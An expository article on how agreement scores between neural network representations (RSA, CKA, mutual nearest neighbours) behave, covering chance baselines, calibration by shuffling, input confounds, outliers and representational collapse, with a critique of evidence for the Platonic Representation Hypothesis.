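# Emergence without collapse in learned representations: what high agreement between models does and does not establish

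## What is being compared when two models are said to agree?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, each of which produces one number. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input. Networks trained separately by different teams, on different data and sometimes for different tasks, often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. If two photographs have nearby representations in one network, they tend to have nearby representations in another. Researchers measure this similarity with an agreement score, and commonly take a high score as a sign that the networks have learned the same concepts. They use such scores to decide which trained network to reuse for a new task, and to compare networks with recordings from brains. Since 2024, researchers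 have also used the scores to argue that capable AI models are converging on a single way of representing the world.

Two models can get a high agreement score for reasons other than shared learning. Unrelated representations can score well above zero by chance. Two networks can also match closely because both have collapsed, meaning that they have discarded most of the differences between their inputs and have little left to differ on. We need to know what the score compares before we can tell these cases from shared learning.

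### Rows correspond, columns do not

Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through a network and records the d numbers that one layer produces for each. These numbers form an n-by-d matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), treats this matrix as the representation. A second network produces a second matrix for the same inputs.

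Comparing two networks' representations unit by unit does not work. The layers may have different widths, such as 500 units in one and 2,000 in the other. Even at equal width, unit 7 in one network need not correspond to unit 7 in the other, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections does not change what the network computes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general version of this freedom. If X is the table of representations and W is the matrix of weights by which the next layer multiplies it, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves the product XW the same. A could be a rotation, for example. Every number in the table can therefore change without changing the network's behaviour.

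Neuroscientists had already met this obstacle when comparing computer models of vision with brain scans, because nothing indicates which unit in the model goes with which channel in the scan. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008) proposed a way round it in *Representational similarity analysis*, and most later methods share the basic idea. Although the columns of the two tables do not correspond, the rows do, since row 12 is the same input in both. One can therefore measure how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compare the two sets of similarities. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the resulting matrix of distances captures which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The two models can also receive different inputs, so long as these are matched, such as a photograph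 for a vision model and its caption for a language model.

### Three agreement scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the most direct version. Write $d_A(i,j)$ for the distance between inputs i and j in model A, and $d_B(i,j)$ for the distance in model B. With n inputs there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and RSA is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(d_A(i,j),\; d_B(i,j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

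Which transformations leave the score unchanged depends on the distance measure. Rotating or shifting the whole cloud of points doesn't change Euclidean (straight-line) distances. The original 2008 version instead compared two inputs by the correlation between their activations, which a rotation can change. The choice of correlation for comparing the two sets of distances also matters. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, not their sizes.

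Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, does depend on sizes. First subtract from each column its mean, so that every column of X and Y sums to zero. Then, in the linear version that most studies use,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The formula looks as though it compares units, since $Y^{\top}X$ holds a product for every unit of one model with every unit of the other. It is algebraically the same as comparing the two n-by-n tables of similarities between inputs, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, and this is why the widths of X and Y may differ. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either cloud of points leaves it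 unchanged. Stretching the cloud in one direction and not in others changes it.

That last property is deliberate. An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), gives a score that no invertible A can alter, which one might want because the next layer can undo any such A. Kornblith and colleagues made two objections to scores of this kind. First, they proved that once the layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs, and the tables have full rank, every such score returns the same value whatever the representations are. With 1,000 images and 2,000 units, for example, CCA gives every pair of full-rank tables the same score. Second, training is sensitive to stretching, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of largest variation, so the relative amount of variation along each direction carries information worth comparing. In their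 experiments, CKA could match corresponding layers across networks where CCA-based scores failed.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if rewriting a model changes some quantity but not what the model computes, that quantity is a property of how the model was written down. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the "query" and "key" vectors inside each attention step can be rewritten almost arbitrarily in this way. On their argument, the angles and lengths of those vectors, and any score built from them, are not facts about the model. This particular rewriting does not affect the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer. Researchers therefore need to report where in the model they read the vectors when they give a CKA value.

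The third score, mutual k-nearest neighbours (mutual k-NN), discards distances once it has used them to find neighbours. For each input i, let $N_A(i)$ be the set of the k inputs closest to it in model A, and $N_B(i)$ the same for model B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\text{mutual } k\text{-NN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

The score stays the same if a model's representations are rotated, uniformly enlarged, or distorted in any way that keeps each input's k nearest inputs the same. The order of those k inputs doesn't matter, nor does the arrangement of inputs further away. The Jaccard version, described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, divides by the size of the two sets' union instead of by k. If two models share 5 of 10 neighbours, the formula above gives 0.5 and the Jaccard version gives 0.33, so scores from the two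 are not directly comparable.

### Four inputs, worked by hand

Three imaginary models each use two units to represent the words cat, dog, car and lorry. Model B is model A after a quarter-turn, which sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x). Model C is model A after a stretch that doubles the gap between cat and dog, and between car and lorry.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
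| cat | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| dog | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| car | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−2.5, −0.5) |
| lorry | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) | (−0.5, −2.5) |

Every coordinate in B differs from its counterpart in A. The first units of the two models correlate at −0.8 across the four words and the second units at +0.8, so averaging over the units would give exactly zero. Now for CKA. The columns already sum to zero, and the three products are

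$$X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}10&-8\\-8&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}-8&-10\\10&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries of each matrix add up to 328, so CKA is 328 / (√328 × √328) = 1. RSA with Euclidean distance is also 1, because the quarter-turn doesn't change the distances between points. Mutual k-NN with k = 1 is 1 as well, because cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbour in both models, and so are car and lorry.

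The measures give different results for model C. Each word keeps its nearest neighbour, and the six distances keep their order, so mutual k-NN and Spearman-based RSA between A and C are still 1. CKA falls to 340 / (√328 × √388), about 0.95. CCA would be 1, since the stretch is an invertible linear map. We can't say whether A and C are "the same representation" until we specify which changes count as mere redescription. Yao and colleagues argue that this specification is part of the claim itself, though papers often omit it.

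### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the weight now given to agreement scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper hypothesizes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different kinds of input, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Here the shadows are images and sentences, and the things are the events in the world that produced them. The conjecture is that as models grow and train on more data for more tasks, they recover the same statistics about which events occur together and how often, whether they started from images or sentences.

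Most of the evidence came from mutual k-NN with k = 10. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs and found that the models that did well on many of 19 test tasks agreed with one another more than the weak ones did. They then took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. This is striking because many of the models had never seen the other kind of data. But the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They had chosen to compare neighbours after early attempts with CKA showed a very weak trend. They reasoned that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may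 not matter much. They also averaged each language model's vectors over the whole caption, because the vector of the last token (a word or piece of a word) gave no strong signal, and they reported the best-matching pair of layers. Their mathematical argument for convergence assumes that each kind of observation preserves everything about the underlying event, which they acknowledge is not true of real captions and photographs.

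### Collapse

Collapse means that a model gives different inputs the same or nearly the same representation. It comes in degrees, and researchers in different fields use the word for rather different events.

In complete collapse, every input receives the same representation. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, explain why this is a constant risk for networks that learn from unlabelled images. Training pushes such a network to give matching vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph, and a network that outputs the same vector for every input does this perfectly. In dimensional collapse, which is milder, the representations still vary, but only along a few of the available directions. Jing and colleagues found dimensional collapse even with a training method designed to push different images apart.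 A number of the 128 directions in their network's output showed practically no variation.

The usual gauge of dimensional collapse is effective rank, an estimate of how many directions a set of representations really uses. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) takes the definition from Roy and Vetterli (2007). Compute the singular values of the centred table, which measure how far the points spread along each independent direction, and divide them by their sum to get shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ Then

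$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

If d directions share the spread equally, the effective rank is d, and if one direction has all of it, the effective rank is 1. Model A above has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which give an effective rank of about 1.75. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) instead uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and this gives 1.38 for the same four points. A fall in effective rank during one training run is informative under either convention, but values from two papers may not be comparable.

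Neural collapse belongs to classifiers, networks that sort inputs into labelled classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after these had stopped making errors on the training set, and observed that all training images of one class converge to a single point in the last layer while the class points become equally spaced, every pair at the same angle. Accuracy on new images improved as this happened. So collapse is not always a fault: these networks lose the differences between one dog and another, which the labels never asked them to keep. (The similar term "model collapse" refers to something else, the decay of generative models that train on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out.)

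Code collapse happens when communicating agents, programs that learn to send each other messages to solve a task together, use only a few distinct messages for many different inputs. In one setting of *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), the agents developed an average of 31 messages for 363 concepts.

### Five claims that a high score is used to support

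When a paper reports high agreement, the conclusion it draws may be any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. The correspondence beats chance. The score is higher than it would be if someone had shuffled the rows of one table, so that cat in one model faced lorry in the other.
2. The models agree on which inputs are related. What is near to what, or nearer than what, is the same in both.
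3. The models agree on distances. They match on how much nearer, as well as on what is nearer.
4. The models hold the same information. Any distinction between inputs that one could recover from the first representation, one could also recover from the second.
5. The models use that information in the same way and mean the same by it.

Much of the recent dispute concerns the step from relations to distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that exact agreement on all distances implies agreement on how every input ranks the others, which in turn implies agreement on neighbour sets, but that neither implication holds in reverse. By their analysis, the idealised Platonic hypothesis amounts to agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion in their scheme, while its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic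 Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations from distances experimentally, scoring models separately on which inputs they connect and on whether the connections have matching lengths. One of claims 2 and 3 can therefore be true and the other false for the same pair of models, as with A and C in the table.

The claim that two models hold the same information is not simply a stronger version of the claim that they agree about distances. Models A and C differ in their distances, but each can be recovered from the other by a stretch, so they hold the same information. Suppose a model D puts cat and dog both at (1.5, 1.5), and car and lorry both at (−1.5, −1.5). It has lost the difference between a cat and a dog, yet its CKA with model A is 0.99, higher than C's. Researchers who want to establish claim 4 therefore usually go beyond scores and test whether one model still works when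 it is fed the other's representations.

Similar representations can also differ in use and meaning. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similar representations can yield different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations. The four words illustrate the first case. If cat trades places with car in model A, and dog with lorry, every distance stays the same, so the altered model scores a perfect 1 with the original on all three measures. But a later layer that treats the upper right of the plane as "animal" would now apply that label to cars. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this point against the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that without some criterion for what fixes a representation's content, alignment between models does not establish that they represent the same thing, or that what they share is more than a spurious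 correlation.

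## How high do agreement scores go when nothing has been learned in common?

The weakest claim a score can support is that two models agree more than unrelated ones would. Even this claim needs a null baseline, the score expected when the two sets of representations are unrelated. For linear CKA in its usual form, this baseline can be 0.5 or even 0.9, depending on how many inputs the researcher used and how wide the layers are.

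### Wide layers agree by chance

Suppose both tables, X and Y, hold only noise. Each has n rows and d columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so row 12 of X is unrelated to row 12 of Y. We can find the expected CKA by estimating each part of its formula.

The numerator is the sum of the squares of the d² entries of $Y^{\top}X$. Each entry is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. Positive and negative products tend to cancel, so each entry is zero on average, but the square of each entry is n on average. The numerator is therefore about nd².

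For the denominator, take $X^{\top}X$. Its d diagonal entries are sums of n squares, so each is about n and its square about n². The remaining entries, roughly d² of them, have squares that average n. The total is dn² + d²n, or nd(n + d), and $Y^{\top}Y$ gives the same total. The denominator multiplies the square roots of these two equal totals, so it is also about nd(n + d). Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

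Two tables of noise score 0.5 when they have as many units as inputs, and about 0.89 when they have eight times as many. Such ratios occur in practice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, with ratios of units to inputs from 0.19 to 8. The problem is also common in brain research, because a scan yields many measurements and each extra stimulus costs money (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*).

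This happens because random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Each model's n-by-n table of similarities between inputs therefore has large numbers on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables look alike even though the models have nothing in common except that each input resembles itself.

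The same effect inflates the score of models that do share something. Suppose each column of X correlates at ρ with one matching column of Y and with no others. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be ρ². Repeating the calculation above for a limited number of inputs gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{n\rho^2 + d}{n+d}$$

This is an average of the true value and 1, weighted by the number of inputs and the number of units.

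| Units per input (d/n) | CKA of unrelated tables | CKA when the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In the bottom row, the scores for a real relationship and for no relationship differ by only 0.03. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of inputs, CKA in this example approaches 1 as the layers widen, however weak the true relationship.

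Unlike this noise, real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so the number of units overstates their effective dimension. For Gaussian data with unequal variances, the calculation gives the same formula with d replaced by the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where the λ's are the variances along the independent directions. Like effective rank, this ratio measures effective dimension. A model's published width is therefore not enough to calculate the baseline. For example, a layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 50, measured on 1,024 inputs, would have a baseline of about 0.05, whereas using the number of units would give 0.8.

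A debiased version of CKA corrects for the width effect by leaving out the diagonal of the similarity tables and adjusting the remaining terms, so that unrelated representations score zero on average. Individual scores can therefore be slightly negative.

Mutual k-NN has a much lower baseline. If an input's k nearest neighbours in model B are unrelated to those in model A, each of A's neighbours has a k/(n−1) chance of also being one of B's, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore k/(n−1). For the 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs of the Platonic experiment, this is about 0.01, compared with the reported high of 0.16. The baseline doesn't depend on the width of the layers, but it is proportional to k, so using 100 neighbours would make it ten times as high.

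Kornblith and colleagues showed that CCA cannot measure similarity meaningfully when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. In the noise experiments of Gröger and colleagues, the average CCA score rose to a peak when the layer width and the number of inputs were about equal, then fell. RSA stayed near zero at every width, which makes sense because it correlates only the distances between different inputs and leaves out the diagonal.

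### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match, as Huh and colleagues did for the Platonic hypothesis. This raises the reported score because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, even when the scores differ only by chance.

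Two models with two layers each offer 4 pairs of layers, and two with 128 layers each offer 16,384. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would lie about 1 standard deviation above the mean on average, and the highest of 16,384 about 4. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper bound that needs no independence. If M is the number of pairs searched, and μ and σ describe the average and spread of the chance scores, then the expected maximum is at most

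$$\mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant C. Neighbouring layers of a real network resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M, but it still tends to grow with depth. The depth effect also builds on the width effect: if chance gives every pair of layers a CKA of 0.5, the search starts from 0.5. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, and their raw scores can rise for both reasons without any increase in what they share.

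### Calibration by shuffling

The baseline depends on the measure, the data and every step of preparation, so a formula for it is of limited use. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the baseline from the representations themselves, using a procedure that works for any score with a known maximum.

1. Compute the score for the correct pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
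3. Put the original score and the K shuffled ones in a single list and sort it from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the entry at position (1−α)(K+1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
4. Rescale the original score s, here with a maximum of 1, so that τ becomes 0 and 1 remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

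Shuffling removes the correspondence between the models but preserves each model's own arrangement of points, including its width, dominant directions and outliers. The shuffled scores therefore show how much agreement these two tables would produce by chance.

The rescaling matters as much as the critical value. In the bottom row of the table above, a true value of 0.25 produced a raw score of about 0.92 against a baseline of 0.89. Subtracting the baseline leaves only about 0.03, but dividing that by 0.11, the distance from the baseline to the maximum score of 1, recovers 0.25. The calibrated score is slightly lower because the critical value lies slightly above the average shuffled score. Consistent with this, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA nearly coincide, both for noise and for data with a shared signal.

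When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best pair. It applies one reordering to every layer of the second model, recomputes the whole grid of layer-by-layer scores and records the highest. The critical value comes from these maxima. Using the same reordering for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the procedure doesn't count them as independent attempts. In a simulation with unrelated layers and eight times as many units as inputs, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with depth, while calibrating the maximum itself did not.

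The remaining synthetic tests varied the number of inputs from 128 to 4,096 and the number of units from 128 to 2,048, using Gaussian noise and noise with more extreme values. Raw scores rose with the ratio of units to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The procedure wrongly reported agreement in at most about 5% of unrelated cases, consistent with the chosen α of 0.05. Gröger and colleagues then added a common signal to both tables and gradually increased the noise. Raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 even when no detectable signal was left, whereas calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Detection improved quickly as the signal grew stronger, and signals spread over 5 or 10 directions remained detectable under more noise than a signal in one direction. The critical value settled after about 50 shuffles, but calibrated scores needed 100 to 200, and Gröger and colleagues recommend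 at least 200. For CKA, the procedure takes 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

Later papers have adopted the method, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* applies it to all its measures. The method's guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable. If a dataset contains ten frames from each of a hundred videos, shuffling all thousand frames destroys the grouping as well as the pairing, and even a crude match between videos will look impressive. Restricting the shuffles to those that preserve the groups fixes this.

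In the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, calibration removed most of the growth in CKA with model size but left the growth in shared neighbours. Calibration cannot detect collapse, because two models that both map every dog to one point and every cat to another still agree far more when their inputs are paired correctly than when the pairing is shuffled.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

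Shuffling breaks every link between two tables, so a score that remains above chance after calibration shows that some link exists, but the models need not have learned it. The most obvious other source is that both models received the same inputs. Almost any network, trained or not, will give two photographs of a bright sky similar representations in its early layers because their pixels are similar.

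Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They made two scrambled copies of a trained network by adding different random noise to every weight. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a version of it trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95. This ordering is clearly wrong if the score is meant to reflect learning. However, the width effect has probably inflated both scores, because only 20 images were used.

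Their correction starts from a third table, $K_0$, which holds the similarities between the raw inputs, for instance between the pixels of each pair of photographs. For each model, they find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits the model's own similarity table K, and subtract it:

$$K' = K - \hat{\alpha} K_0$$

They then compute CKA or RSA from what remains. For CKA, an extra step turns K′ into a valid table of similarities by discarding its negative eigenvalues. In the example above, this "deconfounding" lowered the scrambled pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

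A larger test gave more mixed results. Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on one set of photographs with a network trained on another, and counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 did on deconfounded CKA. On ordinary CKA, either none or 28% did, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block onwards, almost none did even on deconfounded CKA. Cui and colleagues favour the explanation that the two sets of photographs show different kinds of object and the deeper layers really do differ. Another possibility is that deep layers transform the inputs too thoroughly for a simple subtraction to isolate the inputs' contribution. Deconfounding also hardly improved the prediction of behaviour. Across networks tested on corrupted images, the average rank correlation between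 representational similarity and similarity in accuracy rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

Subtracting $K_0$ also removes some pixel structure that a good model should keep, whether the models learned to keep it or simply never lost it. A low deconfounded score therefore doesn't prove that two models share nothing of value.

One result of Gröger and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it comes from inputs with little structure. They fed the same random Gaussian vectors to unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. When such vectors have many dimensions, they are all about equally far apart, so the networks have much less structure to inherit than they would from photographs or sentences. The test shows that sharing inputs need not produce agreement, but it doesn't show that calibration by shuffling would correct for inputs that resemble one another in obvious ways.

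### Untrained networks as a baseline

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones addresses the question of learning more directly. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran 800 reasoning problems through 14 language models and through the same architectures with random weights. The untrained models agreed more, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 for the trained models. These CKA scores are uncorrected, and with only 800 inputs and layers more than 800 dimensions wide, an unknown part of both scores comes from the width effect. The neighbour scores are safer, and they also show more agreement before training. With five neighbours per problem, the untrained models shared 59% of them and the trained models 44%, where chance would give 0.6%.

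Two untrained networks can agree on neighbours almost a hundred times more often than chance. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' shared architecture. The inputs presumably contribute too, since an untrained transformer still passes on some information about which words a problem contains.

They also conclude that training makes models less similar, which is the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts. That doesn't quite follow from the numbers. Training may replace agreement based on the surface of the text with agreement based on its content, and the second kind could be growing while the total falls. A score doesn't separate the two kinds, so subtracting the untrained score from the trained one doesn't show how much of the agreement was learned.

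Networks can also get high similarity scores when what they have learned differs greatly. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared three image networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one not trained at all. CKA between their early layers was high, but the filters in those layers, which detect small patterns in an image, were visibly different. The three sets of representations were also not equally useful for training simple classifiers.

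### A few points can decide the score

CKA adds up squared quantities, so inputs far from the rest have a disproportionate effect. In a copy of model A, we can move lorry very far out on its own side of the plane and leave the other three words, cat, dog and car, where they were. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 towards 0.37. Mutual k-NN with one neighbour falls only to 0.75, because the nearest neighbour changes for just one word, car.

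The figure of 0.37 follows from a theorem by Davari and colleagues. Start from a centred set of representations and make a copy in which a fraction ρ of the points, called S, stays in place, while all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows without limit,

$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{average squared length of all points}}\cdot\sqrt{\text{participation ratio}}$$

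Moving every point but one has the same effect on CKA as moving that one point the opposite way, so a single outlier is the case ρ = 1/n. With four words, the first factor is 1/3. With 10,000 images, it is about 1/10,000, and the limit will normally be close to zero. Two models could therefore agree exactly on 9,999 images and still get a CKA near zero if the last image lies far enough away.

Moving whole groups of points has the same effect at shorter distances. Davari and colleagues took a classifier's last-layer representations of 10,000 training images and shifted one class in a direction that kept it on the same side of every dividing line between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell quickly towards zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy.

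They then trained a network to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Versions with very high CKA between all their layers, and versions with very low CKA, were still about 85.4% to 85.5% accurate. In other versions, with similar accuracy, the grid of layer-by-layer scores formed pictures, including a Christmas tree and a goblin. They examined one of the altered networks and found that it had moved part of a single class far from everything else. They note that ordinary training may rarely produce such arrangements, and present the result as a reason for caution when nobody knows how a model was made.

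An outlier lowers CKA if only one model has it but raises CKA if both do, and there is evidence that shared outliers occur without anyone introducing them deliberately. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that very wide or deep networks contain long runs of layers with very high CKA between them. A single direction accounts for most of the variation in these layers, and removing it nearly eliminated the pattern. A follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), traced the direction to a small number of inputs with extremely large values, which were the same inputs in every layer of the run.

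Calibration doesn't correct for shared outliers. If one input dominates both tables, the correct pairing matches it with itself and gives a CKA near 1. Almost every shuffle pairs it with an ordinary input and gives a CKA near zero, so the critical value is very low and the calibrated score stays close to 1. The agreement isn't due to chance, but it concerns only a handful of inputs. A researcher can check for this by removing the most extreme inputs, or the direction of largest variation, and recomputing the score.

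### Testing the measures

Every measure has weaknesses, and it is hard to find out which is the most reliable because nobody has an independent record of how similar two networks are. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed using behaviour as the standard. If classifiers built on two sets of representations differ in accuracy, a good measure should show a difference between the representations. CKA barely changed when they removed the directions with little variation, even when this made the representations much less useful. A direction with a tenth of the variance of another counts for only about a hundredth as much in CKA, so losing the information in it hardly affects the score. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one cloud of points onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, did well overall.

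Their study covered three measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 24 measures, using six tests on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests are based on behaviour and assume that networks that differ in accuracy, or in their individual predictions, should have different representations. The other four use networks whose relationships the researchers arranged in advance. In one, they trained groups of networks on data with 0% to 100% of the labels randomised. A good measure should score two networks from the same group higher than two from different groups. Two others make the same comparison with groups trained with different degrees of "shortcut", an artificial feature that gives away the answer, or with different amounts of image or text alteration. The sixth test checks that a measure scores adjacent layers of a network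 higher than distant ones.

The table gives results for three measures on a language model (BERT, classifying film reviews) and an image model (ResNet-18). Neighbour overlap is the Jaccard version. Higher values are better in every row. The first two rows and the last show rank correlations with the expected pattern. In the other rows, 1 means that every pair from the same group scored higher than every pair from different groups.

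| Test | CKA, text | CKA, images | RSA, text | RSA, images | Neighbour overlap, text | Neighbour overlap, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Randomised labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
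| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

No measure was best in all three domains. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap was best for images, and measures based on neighbours did well for graphs. Procrustes always ranked in the top half, and RSA did not stand out. In the accuracy row's examples and a matching one for graphs, the highest correlation for any measure was only 0.42. Even two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first rescale the representations often gave quite different results.

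Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure for the task, and Davari and colleagues recommend using several. The benchmark covers only classifiers and, except in its test of layer distance, only their last hidden layer. It ranks measures by whether they put pairs of networks in the right order. Within each test, the networks mostly have the same architecture and receive the same inputs, so a chance baseline of 0.5 would raise all their scores about equally and leave the order unchanged. So CKA's first place for language is not evidence that a CKA of 0.8 between two language models is high.

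## Why can collapsed representations agree almost perfectly?

Even a calibrated score does not indicate how much information two representations contain. Three small calculations show how much agreement can rise when representations lose information.

### Two agents with two symbols

Suppose two agents label objects A or B. Each picks A 95% of the time, ignoring both the object and the other agent. They both pick A for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the objects and both pick B for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

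Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two people who sort the same items into categories, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement one would expect from how often each person uses each category, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, are both 0.905 here, so kappa is 0. The calibration formula of Gröger and colleagues has the same form as kappa, with the critical value in place of $p_e$.

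Raw agreement climbs as the agents use B less often:

| Share of A | Raw agreement | Kappa | Most information a symbol could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0 | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 98% | 0 | 0.08 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The last column gives only an upper limit, and these agents' symbols carry no information about the objects. If both agents always picked A, they would agree on everything and kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0). Agents that learn to communicate can drift towards such codes, as a later section describes.

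### Two points for a hundred images

Kappa exposes the first case because the agents chose independently. Chance correction is no help when two models agree for a reason.

Suppose two models represent the same 100 photographs, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs. Model A gives every cat one representation and every dog another. Model B does the same, but with different points and a different number of units. After centring, model A's cats are all at some point $a$ and its dogs at $-a$, so its table of similarities contains $\lVert a\rVert^2$ for two animals of the same species and $-\lVert a\rVert^2$ for two of different species. Model B's table has the same pattern, with $\lVert b\rVert^2$ in place of $\lVert a\rVert^2$. One table is a multiple of the other, so CKA is 1.

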